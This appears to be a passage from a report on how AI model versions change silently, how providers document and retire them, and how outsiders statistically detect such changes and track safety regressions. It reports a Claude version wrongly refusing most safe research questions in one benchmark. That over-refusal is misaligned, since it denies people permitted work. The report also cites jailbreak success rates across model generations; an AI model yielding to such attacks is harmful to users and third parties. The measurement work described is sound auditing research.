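One version can also have several identifiers. Anthropic calls the October 2025 version of its small model `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` on its own API, but Google Cloud uses `claude-haiku-4-5@20251001`. On Amazon Bedrock, names from that period have an added prefix and suffix. Someone who searches research papers for one of these strings will miss results published under the others.

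The version field in a response is more dependable than the requested name because it can reveal a redirect, as it did with Gemini in 2025. Programs can also look up facts about a model without prompting it. OpenAI's list of models has an optional `shutdown_date` field, and Anthropic's *Models overview* describes a similar service that returns a model's length limits and supported features. Programs can check this information daily, but it covers availability and technical details, not safety.

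### Changelogs

Changelogs are most precise about changes that would break a customer's software. On 17 September 2026 Google replaced one version of its Antigravity agent, which runs code and manages files, with another. The changelog entry lists the old and new names of the tools and their parameters for seven of the agent's functions. The entry contains nothing about how the new version handles harmful requests.

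OpenAI's entry of 5 November 2026 for GPT-6 Cyber has two sentences, one on the model's purpose and one directing customers to the setup guide. Google sometimes links from an entry to a model card, as it did for an image model and a video model on 30 June. Adding a link takes almost no effort, and every entry about a new version could include one.

### Emails before a retirement

OpenAI and Anthropic email customers before they retire a model, but only customers who are still using it. A researcher who tested a model last year and has not used it since will probably not get the email, even though the shutdown will make the experiment impossible to repeat.

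Emails can also go out of date. One OpenAI email, which a developer posted in *Deprecation notice*, gave 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for the speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20`. In November, OpenAI's table of deprecations still listed the model as usable, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027.

In *Clarification needed*, a developer who had learned that `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` would shut down asked whether the alias `gpt-5-mini` would keep working. OpenAI's table now lists the same shutdown date for both names, 11 December 2026, so switching to the alias would not have avoided the shutdown.

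The shutdowns listed in the table also affect published research. OpenAI will shut down its remaining GPT-4o text snapshots on 14 January 2027, along with any models fine-tuned from them. It has already closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers, and from 6 January existing customers cannot start new training either. Betley and colleagues did their main experiment by fine-tuning GPT-4o, so after that date nobody will be able to repeat it through the service.

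### What the providers promise

The table below combines OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's guide to its models, as they stood in autumn 2026. The last row describes what app users have been able to do, rather than what they have been promised.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifiers | Dated names, and some undated ones, presented as snapshots | Every model ID, dated or undated | Stable models "usually don't change"; no specific promise for dated names |
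| Aliases | `chat-latest`; undated names with a dated twin, such as `gpt-5` | Short names of models before the 4.6 generation, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Names containing "latest", such as `gemini-flash-latest` |
| Notice before an alias moves | None in the deprecation policy | None stated | Two weeks by email, for breaking changes |
| Minimum notice before retirement | Six months; three for specialized and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | Two weeks for previews; unspecified "advance notice" for stable models |
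| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Sometimes go to a newer model |
| Choice in the app | Some choice of model, but none between versions of GPT-4o | Paid subscribers can still choose Claude Opus 3 | A choice of model, with no sign of a version change in May 2025 |

OpenAI promises the longest notice but does not always seem to give it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be generally available models, which should get six months' notice. OpenAI announced their shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. The policy allows faster retirement if safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI does not say whether that was the reason.

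Anthropic meets its minimum notice period but now rarely exceeds it. Its five announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days' notice. The latest concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic will retire on 30 November 2026. Two months is usually enough to move a product to a new model, but peer review often takes longer. If a reviewer asks in December for another experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers won't be able to run it on Anthropic's API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so one of them may still offer the model.

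Google's plans for Gemini 2.5 Pro changed twice in five months. In June 2026, Google said it might shut the model down as early as 16 October. On 18 September, it limited the 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, but wrote that the models were "not deprecated". On 2 November, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro. Requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` will go to `gemini-3.8-flash` from 1 December, at the newer model's prices, according to the notes collected by Releasebot. This gave customers 29 days' notice that a stable name would lead to a model from a different product line. The September restriction may matter more to researchers, because anyone new to the model could no longer use it to check an earlier result.

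Google's cloud platform handles retired models differently, typically returning an error when one is requested, according to Google's documentation. Retirement dates can also differ between Google's sites. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found one site giving 20 October 2026 for that model and another giving no date, and asked which was right.

### API customers and app users

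API customers can often keep using a model snapshot until the developer retires it, but app users usually get whichever version the developer has chosen and may not be told when it changes. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 without indicating the change in the Gemini app (9to5Google, 2025). OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but the release notes help only users who look them up.

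App users can also get less warning of a retirement than API customers. In November 2025 OpenAI emailed API customers that it would shut down the `chatgpt-4o-latest` alias in about three months. VentureBeat reported then that OpenAI had announced no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT four days before it shut down the alias, while API customers kept access to the dated snapshots for most of another year.

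Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to all paid subscribers in its app, whereas API customers have to apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

The system prompt also differs between the two groups. Anthropic lists its system prompts among its developer resources, next to release notes and system cards, so readers can check the instructions that its app adds to a conversation. These instructions can have a large effect on test results. The table below shows two results from Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints.

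| Test and version | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handed answers, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.2% | 95.7% |
| Even-handed answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Acknowledged other views, Claude Sonnet 5 | 45.7% | 52.9% |
| Acknowledged other views, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41.4% | 60.2% |

For Sonnet 5, the system prompt was associated with a 9.5-point gain in even-handedness, almost as much as the 11.7 points that API customers gained from the new version. On acknowledging other views, the new version did worse through the API and better in the app. If Anthropic had published only the API results, app users would have read about a regression they did not experience. A published system prompt lets readers see that the instructions have changed, but they need test results to learn what the change did.

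### When the card itself changes

Developers also revise their safety documents after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 opens with a changelog. Its only entry, dated 10 October 2025, records a correction to the first author named in footnote 24. If the log is complete, readers of the September edition can tell that the test results haven't changed without comparing about 150 pages.

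OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra changed much more. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026 and had made six changelog entries by the end of the month:

- On 9 September OpenAI added more on the limits of its alignment tests, and wrote that seeing no failures in them does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.
- The same day it revised a section on whether the model reasons about how it will be graded, and removed a chart that it thought confusing.
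- On 22 September it corrected the HealthBench scores, added the appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and noted that it had updated some alignment tests.
- On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

The HealthBench entry gives the reason for the correction, a misconfigured evaluation, but not the old scores. Anyone who had quoted the old scores during the previous 19 days could see that they were wrong, but needed a saved copy of the card to see by how much. In two lines, OpenAI could have named the test and the version, given the old and new values, and stated whether any conclusion in the card depended on them.

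A card also has to make clear which version of the model each result comes from. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic presents results from the released version unless it states otherwise. But for its assessment of severe risks, it tested several checkpoints and used every score that any of them achieved. This is cautious, but a researcher who repeats one of those tests on the released version may get a lower score even though the model hasn't changed since release.

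### Edits without a changelog

If a document has no changelog, readers can find what changed by comparing it line by line with an older copy from a public web archive or their own files.

In July 2026, Google promised in its model guide to email customers two weeks before changing the version behind a "latest" alias. By October, it had added "For breaking changes" to the start of that promise, which usually means changes that stop existing software from working. A retrained model that works with existing software but refuses fewer dangerous requests might not count as a breaking change, so customers might get no warning of it. Google's API changelog has no entry from July to mid-October about the new wording.

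Anthropic has also shortened the notice it promises before retiring a model, from at least six months in an earlier edition of its *Model Deprecations* to 60 days now.

Occasionally a single copy of a page is enough to show that it was edited. Anthropic's deprecation history has an entry for 4 September 2024 about Claude 1 that recommends `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` as the replacement. That version is dated more than a year after the entry, so Anthropic must have updated the entry since. The new advice helps customers who are still moving their software, but the history no longer records what Anthropic recommended in 2024.

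Archived copies show that an edit happened between two dates, but not the exact day, and an archive can miss an edition that was online only briefly. A saved web page may also lack tables that the site loads separately, which are often the part a researcher wants.

Some services automatically compare versions of web pages, but most of the changes they report are trivial. ConductAtlas recorded 20 changes to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card between 6 July and 30 September 2026. The 15 it describes all concern page titles or links to other articles. For the other five, it gives only the number of sentences that changed. The software compares everything on the page, including links to recent articles, so a new article elsewhere on OpenAI's site can be recorded as a change to the system card.

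The same comparison could also miss an important edit. ConductAtlas counted only 13 sentences on the page, so it must be a summary and not the full card. If OpenAI corrected a test score in the full document, the summary might stay the same. A more useful tool would track the full document, ignore menus and links, and list every changed number.

Automated tracking sometimes finds changes that customers need to know about. Some entries in Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* report only that Google neither added nor removed pages. But on 30 September 2026 the tracker recorded that three of Google's video models, which previously had no shutdown date, would shut down on 22 October.

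### What a researcher should record

A paper that names the model it tested may still not show which version produced the results. Suppose a study sends 500 prompts to `gemini-2.5-pro` on 24 November 2026 and 500 more on 4 December. If Google's redirect starts on 1 December as planned, the second half will go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the first model refuses 10% of the prompts and the second refuses 20%, the study will report a refusal rate of 15%, which is wrong for both. Readers could separate the two halves if the researchers had kept the date of each request or the version named in each response.

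| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The identifier requested and the version named in the response | They can differ after a redirect or when an alias moves |
| The service, such as the Gemini API or Vertex AI | The same name can lead to different versions |
| The date and time of every request, with the time zone | Developers can fix or change how they serve a model without changing its identifier |
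| The full system prompt, the tools and the output limit | Each can change results while the weights stay the same |
| The effort and sampling settings, and the number of runs per prompt | Answers vary from run to run |
| All prompts and raw answers | Others can score them again after the model has gone |
| The same details for any model used as a grader | Its developer can update it too |
| A saved copy of the safety document, with its date | The developer may correct or replace it |

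Researchers could once set the temperature to zero to make a model's answers nearly repeatable. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and Anthropic's API returns an error if someone changes it from the default on Claude 4.7 or later models. Researchers who use these models now have to run each prompt several times and report how much the answers vary.

Researchers studying an app usually can't report a model version identifier, but they can record the model name on the screen, the subscription plan, the effort setting, whether memory was on, and the time of each conversation. They should also note which part of the product they used, since two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at once in August 2026. Readers can then use the release notes to place the result between two announced updates, provided the developer announced every update.

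## Detecting a change that was not announced

If a developer changes a model without announcing it, outsiders can look for the change only in the model's answers. The provider fills in the version field in an API response, so outsiders can't rely on it to rule out a change. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers with public APIs and found none that lets an outsider confirm that the model now answering is the one described in its safety document. Researchers have developed statistical tests that compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones or with those of a trusted copy of the model.

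### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same questions. It measured how much a service could change in three months while keeping its name. It did not uncover a secret update, because OpenAI offered both versions as snapshots.

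| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified 1,000 numbers as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Coding answers that ran exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| The same answers with any text that wasn't code removed | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

In the first edition of the paper, all the numbers in the mathematics test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test made up only of primes, this change looked like a sharp drop in ability. They also pointed out that the June version's code had failed because the paper's checker did not accept the formatting marks the model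 put around it.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt) a great deal while leaving its capability (what it can do) much the same.

The figures in the table come from a revised edition in which half of the numbers are composite, and GPT-4's score still fell by 33 points. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5, so the March version could identify many of them from the last digit alone. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which gives a score close to 50% on a balanced set. It also did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to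 four in June.

The revised results therefore show a real decline for anyone who kept using the same prompt, but they don't show that GPT-4 had lost mathematical ability. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. The distinction between ability and behaviour is less reassuring for safety documents, because they often rely on a model's refusals, which are behaviour.

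Repeated tests of a live service can also show roughly when it changed. *ChatLog* (2023) reports such tests of ChatGPT over several months. ChatGPT's score on one reading comprehension test fell from 58.1% in March to 48.2% in April. Results were stable in April and May and shifted again between June and July, which suggests separate updates.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A model's overall score can change little even when many of its answers change. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical exam fell by only about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that compares the answers themselves and doesn't require knowing which ones are correct.

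The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the live service and to a reference, such as a trusted copy of the model. If the two are the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as much as two answers from the same source resemble each other. The test measures any gap with a quantity known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = [Σ k(r, r′) + Σ k(s, s′)] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 Σ k(r, s) / N²

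Here r and r′ are two different answers from the reference, s and s′ are two different answers from the service, and N is the number of answers from each. The function k, or kernel, measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues had the most success with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

k(y, y′) = the number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

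Answers to different prompts count as having zero similarity. The MMD is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the service's set, minus twice the average similarity between the two sets.

Suppose a tester asks the reference and the service four times each to name a shade of colour in two words. The reference answers "dark red" three times and "dark blue" once. The service answers "light red" three times and "light blue" once.

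1. Within each set, two answers match in 1.5 words on average.
2. Between the sets, the first word never matches and the second matches in 10 of 16 pairs, for an average of 0.625.
3. The MMD is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.625, or 1.75.
4. To see whether chance could produce this value, the tester mixes the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only the original division and its mirror image give an MMD of 1.75 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 2.9%.

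This last step is a permutation test. A real test has far too many possible divisions to try them all, so the tester tries a random sample.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on open models they had altered. They added a hidden watermark to the text or stored the weights at lower precision, which saves money and can slightly change the output. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level, so it would miss a typical alteration almost a quarter of the time. It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the researchers trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text.

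The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each running one provider's copy of one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of the reference copies. At the 1% significance level used, chance alone would probably have produced no more than one such result. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed a modification that could change the output.

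Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI passed every test, and the paper discloses that one of its authors, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of that company. The size of a difference was only moderately related to the change in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39), so an endpoint that fails the test may still work well.

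### Checks cheap enough to run every hour

An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when a researcher wants to check hundreds of services every hour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a much cheaper method for services that reveal token probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. These numbers can change even when the visible answer stays the same.

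The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. They repeat this before and after a possible change, average each token's log-probability for each period, and then average the absolute differences between the two periods across tokens. If one token's average goes from −0.1 to −0.3 and another's from −2.4 to −1.6, the result is (0.2 + 0.8) / 2, or 0.5. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

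This was enough to detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Small updates made with LoRA, which trains relatively few parameters, were much harder to detect. At GPT-4.1's prices, a full test with ten samples from each side costs about 0.03 cents, compared with about 33 cents for Model Equality Testing.

Many API providers do not return log-probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called B3IT that needs only the output. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more possible first tokens are almost exactly tied in probability. At the lowest temperature setting, the model picks one of the tied tokens more or less at random. A tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

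Such a test raises fewer false alarms when it takes more samples. With two tied tokens, three new answers will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time, which would look like a broken tie. With ten new answers, this happens about 0.2% of the time. B3IT takes three answers to each of five prompts and averages the results. In live monitoring, the researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

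| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the API must provide | Text | Log-probabilities | Text at the lowest temperature |
| Yearly cost of hourly sampling | $146 | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Accuracy on altered models (AUC) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Live endpoints tested | 31 | 189, for over four months | 53, for 23 days |
| Result | 11 differed from published weights | 37 suspected changes | 8 suspected changes |

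AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher alarm score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs and the AUC for Model Equality Testing come from the 2025 comparison, which used that method's original settings. In 2026 the B3IT researchers tuned Model Equality Testing and reached an AUC of 0.88 for $67 a year. In both comparisons, a team tested its own new method on a benchmark that one of the two teams had built, so independent tests might show smaller advantages for the new methods.

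The false alarm rate for live services is unknown because providers rarely confirm or deny a change. Hourly tests at the 5% level would produce about 440 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. Log-probability tracking therefore reported a change only if the score was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above 1.0. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, although one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

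Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight changes reported in the 2026 study, the redirection of a small Mistral model to a different, larger one.

Almost all of the 37 changes found in 2025 affected open models run by other companies. The researchers found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints, although they would have found about six at the average rate across all providers. This is good evidence that OpenAI's API models were relatively stable in those months. They did find a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

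### When a provider may be cheating

Some companies resell access to other developers' models, and a dishonest one could save money by substituting a cheaper model. Auditors can check for this by comparing the reseller's outputs with those from the developer's official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that Model Equality Testing of three resellers often found differences from the official service, including for GPT-5. Passing the test does not prove that a reseller is serving the genuine model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

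*KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The test detected all 155 substitutions that the researchers tried across 16 commercial endpoints, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. Sixteen comparisons are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because a test with a true rate of 17% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

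A provider that knows about the tests can try to evade them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognize benchmark prompts and send only those to the real model, or that mix the real model's answers with those of a substitute. Unusual prompts are easier to recognize, a weakness that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also discusses. For example, a single "x" sent every hour is conspicuous. A developer that forgot to announce an update has no reason to evade tests, so evasion matters more for audits of resellers.

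### Closed models have no outside reference

Outsiders can catch a dishonest reseller by comparing its answers with those from the official API, but they can't use that API as an independent check on the developer that runs it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their main models, so outsiders can compare a service only with its own past answers. Someone must have collected those answers before the change, because nobody can now sample an earlier version such as the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

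The tools are also least suited to the newest closed models. In 2025, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. B3IT needs the lowest temperature setting, but Anthropic's recent models accept only the default. The researchers looked for border inputs mainly on inexpensive endpoints and found at least one on 78% of them.

Contracts can be another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either prohibit benchmarking or have terms on competing products that might also apply to benchmarking. They propose legal protection for good-faith benchmarking for research or auditing.

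An unchanged model's answers can vary from run to run. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation. Requests may also go to different hardware. A tester needs to measure this variation before interpreting a difference in answers. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions. Between two runs of the same version, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while 27% differed between March and June.

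A statistically significant result shows that the output changed, but not whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or new hardware. A more sensitive test will also detect more changes that make no practical difference to users.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Sometimes users notice a change before the developer understands it. In early August 2025, some people reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic had not replaced the models they were using with new versions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models:

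- **Routing:** From 5 August some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16%.
- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August a configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. Some people who wrote in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
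- **Token selection:** New code deployed in late August exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed that this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected two other models.

Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. It fixed the routing fault on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the problematic conversations.

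The faults affected people very unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. An earlier status notice, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025, quoted in Willison, 2025), mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was a fair description of most of August, but it gave readers little idea how many people were affected.

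An outside monitor could easily have missed the early stage. If it had sent three requests a day from 5 to 28 August, and each had a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance of any being affected would have been only 44%, and a single odd answer would not have stood out. A test with 250 answers would have included about two affected ones. These methods work best when a change affects every request, as a new version normally does.

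Complaints from thousands of users cover far more situations than a monitor can, but users also complain when nothing has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common explanation for the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it. Anthropic found the early reports about its own models hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the systems that serve users.

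### Using fixed safety prompts

To find out whether a change affected safety, a researcher needs safety results from before and after it. The simplest way to get them is to keep a fixed set of prompts and run it repeatedly:

1. Collect harmful requests as well as harmless ones that look dangerous. Send each several times and save every answer.
2. Run the whole set again straight away to measure normal variation.
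3. Repeat it on a schedule, and also whenever a cheap monitor raises an alarm.
4. Score the old and new answers with the same grader, and compare them prompt by prompt.

The schedule is necessary because a change may not trigger an alarm. If a developer weakens a classifier that acts only on dangerous requests, the model will respond to "x" exactly as before. Like a developer's own tests, the set also has to be large enough to detect the regressions that matter.

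Comparing individual prompts can reveal changes that an average conceals. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of prompts on which the type of outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for prompt x. Suppose that out of 200 prompts, ten change from refused to answered and ten from answered to refused. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 10% because 20 outcomes changed, and the researcher has those 20 prompts to read. A high D isn't necessarily bad, because an update may correct mistakes. The measure misses cases in which the model answers both times but the second answer is more dangerous.

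*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) gives similar advice to companies that build on a model. Its early experiments suggest that tests organized by type of risk can reveal regressions that don't show up in overall scores.

The choice of prompts can create a false trend. If a researcher keeps only the jailbreaks that worked on the first run, and each works half the time, the success rate will fall from 100% to about 50% on the next run even if the model has not changed. Old attacks can also make a new version look safer than it is. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks that drew harmful content from one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. But new attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 (33.7%) than on Gemma 2 (19.0%), although the study had only three runs per model. A researcher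 therefore needs some new attacks alongside the fixed set.

Scoring needs similar care. In the Gemma study, counting every answer that wasn't a refusal as harmful overstated the number of successful attacks at least twofold. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers eight model releases, also recommends measuring refusals separately from harmfulness. The newer GPT and Claude versions it covers refused much less often than their predecessors, but that alone doesn't mean they are more harmful.

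The date in the system prompt can affect a model's responses. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that varying the date among plausible values did not significantly change how often models refused safe prompts, but it did affect jailbreaks that researchers had selected because they worked under one particular date. A researcher who controls the system prompt should keep the date fixed.

*RefusalBench* (2026) found a clear change between versions by sending a fixed set of 141 biology prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. Each prompt's usual outcome was the same on Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On Opus 4.7, 23 prompts changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur about once in four million comparisons.

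The rate of wrong refusals for safe research questions rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. The versions already refused all of the more sensitive requests that the researchers thought they should refuse, so the set of prompts could show the drawback of the stricter behaviour but little of any benefit. Harder prompts might have revealed a benefit.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fixed set of 100 sensitive questions and found that it had improved between March and June. It answered fewer of the questions and became more resistant to a popular jailbreak, which drew direct answers to 78% of them in March and 31% in June. Like the *RefusalBench* researchers, they compared versions that the developer had released openly. The monitors that found unexplained changes in live services did not test safety.

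Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers should have to update their documentation if a model's answers to a large set of ordinary prompts drift past a threshold, and fully re-evaluate the model if its refusals on a fixed safety set change significantly. Their thresholds are only illustrative, and they warn that developers might train models to do well on the fixed set. Keeping some of the prompts private would help, but testers would have to replace them from time to time because the developer receives every prompt sent to its API.
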